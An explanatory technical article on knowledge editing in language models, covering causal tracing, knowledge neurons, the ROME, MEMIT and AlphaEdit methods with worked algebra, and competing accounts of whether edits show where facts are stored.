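# What knowledge edits and concept composition show about where language and multimodal models store facts

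## What it means for a model to store a fact in a particular place

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and the trained model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The model contains no readable table of facts, so the weights must encode this one somehow. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find out which weights do.

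A common way to find where a model stores a fact is to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. If a small change to a few weights makes the model put the Space Needle in Paris, that may suggest those weights stored its location. Researchers then ask the altered model to combine the new fact with others (if the Space Needle is in Paris, its country is France) or, if the model generates images, to draw the altered concept together with something else. They disagree about how much either outcome reveals about storage. This matters to developers who want to correct an outdated fact or remove dangerous information, because a fact that an edit only hides may come back.

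### From a sentence to an answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows the Space Needle sentence as tokens for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, which is small by present standards. The tokens are "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city" and "of", and GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next token.

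Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, so the sentence produces a grid of hidden states, nine tokens wide and 28 layers high. Two components do the work inside a layer. Attention moves information between tokens: it can carry "Space" and "Need" over to "le", so that one vector stands for the whole name. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately, and many researchers think the model recalls facts there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

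$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a$ is what attention contributes and $m$ is what the MLP layer contributes. The formula is a sum, and a good deal turns on that. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not wipe it clean, so a contribution from an early layer can last until the final answer, and a later layer can outweigh it.

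An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix turns the incoming vector into a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons, and the second turns that pattern into the vector that the layer adds. Researchers often read this as a lookup, with the activity as a key and the output as the value stored under it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a per-neuron reading, in which every neuron has its own key and value, from a per-layer reading, in which the activity of the whole layer forms a single key. Researchers who hold the per-neuron view will look for a fact in particular neurons, while on the per-layer view it makes more sense to look for it in an entire matrix.

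Word order also matters, because in GPT-type models a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When the model processes "le", it cannot yet use the words "is in the city of", and the sentence could still turn out to be about the tower's height or its architect. The MLP layers at the name must therefore retrieve many facts, as the essay *But is it really in Rome* points out, and attention at the end of the sentence picks out the relevant one. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes the same process as the usual account in earlier research, in which attention gathers the name into its last token, MLP layers enrich that token with attributes, and the final token of the prompt extracts the attribute that the sentence calls for. The paper adds that when the relation follows the name, as it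 does here, deeper layers at the later tokens can also supply the fact.

### Replacing a fact and scoring the result

Experiments use a standard form for facts, the fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to replace one fact or concept and leave the rest alone. For example, an edit might replace Seattle with Paris. The edit site is the part of the model that the edit may change, which can be a layer, a matrix, a neuron or an attention head (one of the units that work in parallel inside attention).

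Researchers favour triples largely for convenience. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that triples supply a clear thing to change, a clear target output and established measures. It remains open whether other kinds of learning follow the same patterns. Triples also have a direction. According to Meng and colleagues, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so what a reader would count as one fact may be two for the model.

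Three scores are now standard for evaluating edits, and most experiments compute them on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built for this purpose. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt. The paraphrase score is the same share on rewordings of that prompt, such as "You can find the Space Needle in the city of". The neighbourhood score measures whether the edit leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle.

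Paraphrases test whether the model knows the new fact or only repeats the words by rote, a distinction made on the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Neighbouring prompts are included because an edit can easily change other facts too. When Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J ordinary further training (fine-tuning) on the new fact at a single layer, the model favoured the new object over the old one on 100% of edited prompts and 96.6% of paraphrases, but it still favoured the old object on only 10.3% of neighbouring prompts.

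Scores with similar names can differ in strictness. Hase and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement an edit achieves,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new object. Suppose an edit lifts "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.50 while "Seattle" falls to 0.40. By the efficacy score of Meng and colleagues that is a complete success. By the formula above it earns about 0.49.

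### Using two facts at once

All three scores test one fact at a time. Composition means using two or more stored facts or concepts to produce one answer or image. It is relevant to modularity, the degree to which one piece of knowledge can be removed, changed or recombined without changing the others.

In text, the usual test is a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives the example "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" A model has to identify the tallest building as the Burj Khalifa, then place the Burj Khalifa in the United Arab Emirates. The Burj Khalifa is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the question doesn't mention.

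In a chain of facts, the object of one fact is the subject of the next, so replacing one fact can change everything after it. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) describes this for chains of any length. For example, the answer to "In which country is the city where the Space Needle stands?" depends on two facts, that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that Seattle is in the United States. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the answer should be France.

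Here the edited object, Paris, is the bridge. The answer, France, does not appear in the edit, so the model has to get it from an older fact about Paris. In the question "In which city is the observation tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair?", the bridge is the Space Needle, which the model had already learned, and the correct answer after the edit is "Paris", which the edit trained the model to produce. Because of this difference, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) separates the two kinds of question. A model that has only learned to produce "Paris" might pass the World's Fair question and fail the one about the country, and an average over both would hide the failure.

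Similar tests exist for models that handle images. A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description. A vision-language model takes in images as well as text and answers in text. The LLaVA-style systems in *Too Late to Recall* (2025) are vision-language models built on an existing language model. A unified multimodal model both answers in text and generates images. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines an edit to a model that takes in images by an image, a text and the answer the model should give to the pair.

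### Three things that "localised" can mean

Much of the apparent conflict over whether models keep facts in particular places comes from a single word with three meanings.

Representational localisation means that the knowledge can be read out from a small set of units. One simple readout multiplies a hidden state by the matrix that the model uses at its final step to score every token in its vocabulary. Benz and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", and found "Seattle" among the ten highest-scoring tokens as early as layer 3. To support a claim of localisation, a readout has to work on examples that were not used to build it, and to beat the same readout applied to comparable units elsewhere. Even then, it shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it.

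Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units changes how the model expresses the knowledge. Some models contain many alternative MLP layers, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used differences between languages to identify a few experts associated with particular facts, and the model recalled those facts less accurately when those experts were switched off. Switching a unit off tests whether recall depends on it. Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, can test whether a unit is enough to restore the answer. In causal tracing, a widely used form of patching, the experimenter corrupts the subject's name with noise and then restores clean hidden states one location at a time.

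A component can be sufficient for a model to produce a fact without being necessary. If the model has a backup, switching off the usual source of the fact may change nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that a unit can have a large effect on the answer but account for little of how the model arrives at it. A causal claim therefore has to specify the intervention and include a control that applies the same intervention to other units.

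Editable localisation means that the knowledge can be changed by updating a small region of the model's own weights. For example, Meng and colleagues made a model associate the Space Needle with Paris by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. Good results on all three scores show that the region can be edited, but showing that it is special also requires the same method, with an update of the same size, to do worse in other regions. MLP layers are the usual target, though *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) treats them as a reasonable default rather than a necessity. In that paper, amplifying an existing channel in attention had the intended effect in 88 to 91% of trials. Installing a new behaviour in attention was harder, and succeeded when the edit also changed which tokens the attention head draws on.

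The three senses can point to different layers for the same fact. In the example from Benz and colleagues, "Seattle" is readable at layer 3, while causal tracing on the same prompt points to layer 18. The editing software they used rewrites layer 17 of this model by default, whatever the fact. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Evidence for one sense is therefore not evidence for another, and a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

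### Units, budget and test questions

A bare statement that a fact "is in layer 18" leaves out most of what anyone would need to check it.

To say where a model stores a fact, we have to specify the units, because the same activity can look scattered or compact depending on how we describe it. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. Such a feature is spread widely when measured in neurons but may be a single direction. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that it may be too rigid to assume a fact sits in a few neurons.

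A claim that a model stores a fact in a particular place also has to state how many units the readout or intervention may use. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) point out that if an experimenter could edit half of a model's attention heads, it would be no surprise to get any behaviour. Success with that many edits would therefore provide very little evidence about where the fact is stored.

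The set of test questions is the easiest of the three to overlook. When Benz and colleagues changed the Space Needle prompt to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the layer identified by causal tracing moved from 18 to 14. Three wordings of the Eiffel Tower prompt gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These results show that the layer found with one prompt may depend partly on its wording. They don't establish how often such shifts occur, because they are single examples that the researchers chose to demonstrate a piece of software.

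### Four accounts of a successful edit

Suppose an edit at some site in a model works, and the model now completes a sentence with "Paris". Researchers have offered at least four explanations of what happened.

On the one-site account, the fact was stored at the edit site and the edit replaced it. Meng and colleagues proposed a version of this: MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while processing the last token of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact equally well. An edit that works one layer further up would therefore not count against their account, but one that works just as well far outside that range would.

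The several-places account holds that the model can retrieve a fact in more than one way. Hochman and colleagues took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and let only selected layers process the real name, while the layers in between received hidden states from a run about Bill Gates. They then searched for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German". Across 2,000 prompts per model, such a set contained about six layers on average in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input embedding. For roughly 80% of the facts in each model, a second, deeper set also worked. They suggest that an edit succeeds by acting at a stage that the computation has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored, but say it is unclear whether a model ever uses the second set in an ordinary run.

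The override account comes from Hase and colleagues. Causal tracing placed many of the 652 facts they examined in GPT-J outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within those layers still change facts. Since every layer adds to a running sum, they reasoned, a strong enough contribution at one layer can outweigh the others. The old fact would still be in the weights. Benz and colleagues report a case that fits this account, though it is only one case. Unedited, GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a token linked to South Africa first enters the top ten at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" is already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced one birthplace with another in the same record, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

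On the shortcut account, the edit ties the subject's name to the new word without changing any fact about the subject. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual objective encourages this, because it rewards the model for producing the new word after the name and doesn't teach it when to withhold that word. The paper compares edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change flips a network's output. *But is it really in Rome* gives informal examples that fit this account. After an edit about where cheese comes from, the answer for "fromage" did not change, and an edit to an actress's mother tongue had no effect when the prompt described her by one of her films.

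The accounts differ in what they lead one to expect from further tests.

| Account | Edits at other sites | Reworded questions | Combinations of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | Fail, or do clearly worse | New answer in every wording that draws on the site | New fact carries over wherever the model reads the site again |
| Several places | Work at more than one site | Old answer returns when a wording draws on an unedited place | Mixed, depending on which place each step draws on |
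| Override | Work at many sites, wherever tracing puts the fact | New answer as long as the edit's contribution outweighs the old one | Old fact resurfaces when a step bypasses the edit |
| Shortcut | Work at many sites that process the name | New word follows the name even where it is wrong; descriptions without the name fail | New word may appear as the answer, but its consequences do not follow |

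The table omits success on the edited prompt because all four accounts make it about equally probable, so it gives little reason to favour one over another. Wang and Veitch reached the same conclusion from experiments on truthfulness, in which edits to randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to the heads a search had selected.

Edits at other sites can count against the one-site account, but they do little to distinguish the other three. Rewordings and combinations distinguish them better. The several-places and override accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because both allow the old answer to come back. But if the fact is stored in several places, editing all of them at once should stop the old answer from returning. More than one account can be true at once, and different accounts can be true of different editing methods. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy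 of an Edit*, still describe it as unclear how models implement edits internally.

A model can fail to produce a fact that it has stored. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes models that learned facts as plain statements and then almost never produced them in a list format (0.1% of the time in one set of runs). Copying in a hidden state from the end of a statement, at layer 3, raised that to 94.5%. A hidden state from a statement about a different fact raised it to 93.6%, so the copied state cannot have been supplying the answer. The models had stored the facts but could not retrieve them in that format. A model that fails to answer a reworded question after an edit could be failing for the same reason.

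Whether an edit carries over to questions that combine facts can also depend on whether the model can return to the place where the fact is stored. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) examines a model that goes back to its memory at every step of a question. The expert that supplies a fact for a direct question also supplies it when the same fact is the second step of a two-hop question. Suppressing that expert throughout cut recall to 17% on average, while suppressing a wrong expert left it at 100%. In such a model, an edit to the expert should therefore carry over to combinations. An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once per token, from bottom to top. By the time it has worked out the bridge entity, which links the two facts, it may already have passed the layer that holds the second fact. An edit to that layer can then fail in a two-hop question even if the fact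 is stored nowhere else.

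## Tracing a fact to a layer and rewriting it there

Between late 2020 and 2022, researchers went from describing what activates MLP layers to rewriting single facts inside them. The success of these edits then became a main argument that the facts had already been stored there. The models in these experiments are small and old by present standards, but editing methods in 2026 still rely on the same view of the MLP layer and much of the same algebra.

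### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a weighted sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which is its part of the first matrix, and a value $v_i$, which is its part of the second. The better $x$ matches $k_i$, the more of $v_i$ the layer adds to the hidden state.

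Even an untrained network with this structure fits the formula, so the formula alone doesn't show that the layer stores anything. To find out what text activates the keys, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

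The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix gives the token that the value favours most. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, this token matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but it holds for a small minority of neurons.

A neuron that responds to a topic, such as text about television shows, need not hold any fact about a particular show. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least about 68% of their examples, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. So if a layer does recall facts, it may do so through combinations of neurons.

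### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless looked for individual neurons that express individual facts. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and can read the text on both sides of them. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each MLP neuron an attribution score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

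where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter sets the activity to a fraction $\alpha$ of normal. In effect, the calculation turns the neuron up from zero in small steps and adds up how much the answer responds.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the grammar of one wording, so they then kept only the neurons that recurred across most rewordings of the fact. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required share of rewordings until the average lay between two and five.

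The interventions are better evidence. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03% of its starting value, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by just 1.47%. The attribution scores therefore identify neurons that affect the answer, though on average about 70% of the original probability remains without them.

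To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the values of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each value and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to the relation rather than the particular fact.

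Most of the neurons were in the top layers. But the researchers scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces the answer, so they could not have found a site at the subject's name even if there was one. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later questioned whether such neurons should be interpreted as knowledge.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues searched every token of the prompt using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

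1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the experimenter saves all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the model. The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of such vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which subject the sentence concerns.
3. In the restoration run, the name is just as noisy, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the clean one. The model then continues without further interference.

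Let $P$ be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{restored}}$ its probability in the restoration run. The total effect is how much the noise costs, and the indirect effect of a hidden state is how much of that loss the state can win back on its own:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_* \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{restored}} - P_*$$

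Meng and colleagues averaged both effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states could recover much of the lost probability at two locations. One was the last token of the prompt in the top layers, as expected, because the model's output is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring one vector recovered a little under half of the lost probability.

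A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring it at layer 15 also restores whatever the earlier layers contributed at that token. The peak at layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that layer 15 retrieved the fact. To separate the components, the researchers restored only what the MLP layers or only what attention had added. At the last subject token, the MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

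These two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. Tracing therefore supports a claim about roughly ten of the 48 layers, not about a single matrix. Hochman and colleagues used a different method and reached a compatible result, finding that the model needed several layers to produce a fact.

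Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP layers transform the information at this token or only pass it along. They restored a clean hidden state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. This suggests that a low-layer state identifies the subject but is of little use until the middle MLP layers have processed it, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers.

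Some facts depart from the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". The best layer also differs between facts. Choosing it separately for each fact raised the restored probability to 19.5%, a gain of about 11 points, compared with 8.7 points for the fixed layer. The overall pattern held under other kinds of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough, and it also appeared in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

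It has also appeared in newer designs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including some that generate text by filling in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. In all four, an early site at the last subject token depends mainly on MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position depends mainly on attention. The early peak was weaker in the masked diffusion models, even among facts of similar confidence, so their recall is probably more spread out.

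### The localisation hypothesis

The traces led Meng and colleagues to the one-site account. Their hypothesis places a fact in the MLPs of specific middle layers, as the model processes the last token of the subject. The outputs of these MLPs add up in the hidden state, and attention in the high layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

They also conjecture that "any fact could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers", based on earlier work that found that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour.

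Meng and colleagues tested this by choosing one middle layer and trying to write an arbitrary fact into it.

### How ROME rewrites one matrix

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer. They treat this matrix, $W$, as a memory that returns a value $v$ when multiplied by a key $k$. This is the per-layer reading, in which a key is the activity of the whole layer.

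Suppose that training has stored many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. If $W$ is the best fit to these pairs, in the sense of minimising the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, then it satisfies

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The edit should produce a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but returns exactly $v_*$ for the new key $k_*$. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and one can solve it with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative of

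$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives

$$\hat{W} K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The expression for $\Lambda$ follows from the requirement that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Its numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The change to $W$ is called "rank-one" because it is a column vector times a row vector.

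A layer with two neurons and two outputs shows what this does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, and let $k_* = (1,1)$ and $v_* = (3,1)$. The present output for $k_*$ is $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(2,0)$. The denominator is 2, which makes $\Lambda = (1,0)$, and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

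The new matrix returns $(3,1)$ for the key $(1,1)$, as required. For the key $(1,-1)$, which is at right angles to $k_*$, it still returns $(1,-1)$. But for the key $(1,0)$, which partly overlaps with $k_*$, it now returns $(2,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$. A fact stored under that key would change even though nobody meant to edit it.

The matrix $C$ determines which outputs this damage affects most. Suppose the layer holds four old pairs under the key $(1,0)$ for every one under $(0,1)$, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then gives $\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. The output for $(1,0)$ shifts by 0.4 instead of 1, and the output for $(0,1)$ shifts by 1.6 instead of 1. ROME therefore moves the disturbance towards directions that the layer uses less. The real $K$ is not available, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the layer's activity on a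 sample of Wikipedia text.

They still have to choose the key and the value. For the key, they feed the model 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and average the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name. They use many texts because the activity depends somewhat on the words before the name.

They find the value by gradient descent on a vector $z$, without changing the model's weights. They substitute $z$ for the MLP layer's output at the last subject token, run the rest of the model, and adjust $z$ to make "Paris" more probable after the prompt. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The final $z$ is $v_*$.

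### What a successful rewrite adds to the evidence

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%, and on paraphrases from 21.3% to 88.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6% and 82.1%. A version of MEND, an auxiliary network that predicts weight changes, did better than ROME on paraphrases (99.3%) after training on the same kind of data. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed under any method, but Meng and colleagues considered this score insensitive to damage, which is most likely among closely related subjects.

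CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are a stricter test of that damage. For GPT-2 XL, on 7,500 of the dataset's false facts, the scores in per cent were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
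| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Other than ROME, the methods that reliably installed the new fact either failed on many paraphrases or changed many neighbouring facts. ROME mostly avoided both problems. The method of Dai and colleagues barely worked, but they had designed it for BERT, a different type of model.

In free text generated after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy both before and after the edit. The new field therefore affected sentences that the edit had not targeted, although the model invented the details. CounterFact's paraphrases are also an easy test in one respect, because they restate the fact and never negate it, and edited models later did badly on negated questions.

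Success on the edited prompt is weak evidence of where the fact was stored, because the edit works whether or not the matrix had previously contributed anything to "Seattle". The search for $v_*$ accepts any vector that makes the rest of the network produce "Paris", and the update then forces the matrix to return that vector for the Space Needle's key. The formula uses the old output $Wk_*$ only to subtract it.

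The paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are more informative because they show that the activity at the last subject token can serve as an address for a fact. It stays similar enough across sentences for the new value to appear, and differs enough between subjects for most other facts to survive. Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around the 18th layer, within the range that causal tracing had identified. They took this agreement to confirm that the middle MLP layers store the associations. By contrast, edits to attention in the late layers made the model repeat the new fact by rote.

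Because this agreement is between averages, it shows only that edits tend to work in the region where tracing finds large effects. It does not show that tracing a particular fact reveals the best place to edit it, a claim Hase and colleagues later disputed. The conjecture that any of these middle layers could hold any fact also weakens the inference, because a successful edit to one layer would then not show which layer held the original fact.

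### Spreading an edit over several layers

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT.

The first change is to the algebra. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as pursuing the same goal, to memorise new pairs while preserving old ones. ROME makes memorisation an absolute requirement, whereas MEMIT makes it one more term in the squared error. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, and the gaps between desired and present outputs as the columns of $R$, the update is

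$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ again summarises the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how much they count against the new ones. In the two-neuron example, with $C_0$ as the identity, the key $(1,1)$ now returns $(2.33, 1)$ and not the full $(3,1)$. In exchange, the output for the bystander key $(1,0)$ shifts by 0.67 instead of 1. The advantage of the compromise is that one formula handles a whole batch of facts together.

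The second change is to edit a range of layers. ROME uses tracing to select a single layer, but Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues use it to select the range where MLP layers appear to matter, which in GPT-J is layers 3 to 8. For each fact, they first search for a hidden state at the last subject token in layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. They then work upwards, with layer 3 supplying one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes a roughly equal share. Because a change in one layer alters the input to the next, they recompute the activations after editing each layer.

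"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" tests its method, MEMIT, by inserting 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. Accuracy on these facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and accuracy on paraphrases reached 89.7%. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME inserted the same facts one at a time, accuracy fell to 21.0% on the edited facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

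MEMIT is consistent with the view that several middle layers jointly build up what the model recalls about a subject, but it doesn't test that view against alternatives. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so dividing a change among six layers should work whether or not those six originally stored the fact together.

MEMIT also has limits when edits are made one after another rather than in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the neighbourhood score fell continuously as the edits accumulated. MEMIT also forgot some of its earlier edits, though almost three times fewer than ROME did.

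### Protecting other facts by projection

The two-neuron example suggests a remedy. An edit leaves a key's output alone if the change to the matrix, multiplied by that key, gives zero. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, build this condition into the update. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that these keys don't use, which together form the null space of $K_0$. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an update that acts along those directions, so that

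$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the small example, suppose $(1,0)$ is a key to protect. The only unused direction is then $(0,1)$. Leaving aside a penalty that AlphaEdit places on large updates, the edit now gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix still returns $(3,1)$ for $(1,1)$, and the output for the protected key $(1,0)$ stays the same. But the key $(0,1)$ now returns $(2,1)$, a larger change than the previous edit caused, and the output for $(1,-1)$ now changes too. If both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ needed protection, no direction would be left for an edit.

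Real layers come close to that situation because the 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the layer's neurons, leaving few directions entirely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$ below 0.01), so the mathematically exact guarantee holds only approximately in practice. For sequences of edits, they also add a term that penalises interference with earlier edits.

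After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches, Llama 3 8B had an efficacy score of 98.9% and a paraphrase score of 94.2% with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% with MEMIT. In GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6% and 95.5%, which left much less room for improvement. AlphaEdit still lowered Llama 3's neighbourhood score from 89.5% to 67.9%. That is much better than MEMIT's 51.6%, but many facts about similar subjects changed, presumably because the sampled keys don't protect them well enough.

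Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the released code again and obtained nearly the same three scores at 2,000 edits. They then kept going. The efficacy scores on CounterFact, in per cent, were:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |
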